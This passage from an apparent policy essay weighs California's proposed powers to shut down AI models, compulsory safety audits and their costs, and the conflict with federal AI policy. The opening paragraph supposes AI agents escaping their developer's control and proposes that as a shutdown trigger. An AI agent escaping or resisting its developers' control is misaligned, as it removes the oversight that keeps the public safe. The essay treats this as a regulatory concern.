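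Officials may be more likely to use the power too late than too often. Shutting down a popular model causes immediate and visible losses, while nobody can prove that a catastrophe would have followed otherwise. The FAA hesitated in the same way after the first 737 MAX crash. California could reduce the temptation to wait by defining some triggers beforehand, such as a developer's failure to regain control of escaped agents within a set number of hours.

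### Objections to compulsory audits

Industry groups argue there are too few competent auditors. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance (BSA) said in a statement reprinted by the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and sufficient resources. In August 2026 BSA called SB 813 premature and said the bill did not do enough to ensure that IVOs were competent and credible.

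Auditors are in short supply, but few people will train as auditors if no firm is required to hire them. AB 1405 also supplies some of the rules of conduct that the alliance said were missing. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as the groundwork for future audit requirements and expects that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit." A legislature could begin by requiring audits of only the few largest developers, at the level of assurance that auditors can provide now.

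Auditors might also come to share the developers' outlook, especially if the same small group visits the same companies every year. Rotating auditors would help, as would a waiting period before they can join a developer. Publishing reviews, as Anthropic suggests, would also let outsiders compare auditors and notice one that never disagreed with its clients.

Confidentiality is a more practical difficulty. An auditor that examines several developers could leak one company's methods to another, and detailed findings about a model's dangers could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The agreement should still allow auditors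 to report dangers to the regulator, because otherwise the developer could use it to conceal them.

Smaller firms would find audits harder to afford. A $2 million audit would take 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, but 10% for a start-up that earns $20 million. The seriousness of this problem depends on which companies would have to be audited. Newsom's office says that the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, whereas Anadolu describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models. If the legislature kept SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same audit would cost every company above it less than 0.4% of its revenue. But an exemption based only on revenue would miss any small company that built a dangerous model.

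### The conflict with federal policy

California's plans also conflict with the Trump administration's policy. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that called for national AI standards and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to California Insider's *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse*. Trump argued that excessive state regulation was stifling the industry. Companies have a legitimate interest in avoiding 50 different sets of tests, and a single federal regulator could afford more specialists than most states.

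An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Congress could do so, or a court could find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The shutdown power would be the easiest part to challenge, because a California order might switch off a model for users in every other state. California could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the state's rules on pork sold there, even though nearly all the pigs came from elsewhere. But those rules applied only to sales in California. An order limited to California users would be easier to defend in court but would do little against a model that threatened computers everywhere.

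Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or to treat it as a minimum that states could exceed. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has just won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation. Developers could lawfully resist California's rules by lobbying Congress to replace them with weaker ones. A long court case could also weaken the rules' effect if a judge suspended them until the case ended.
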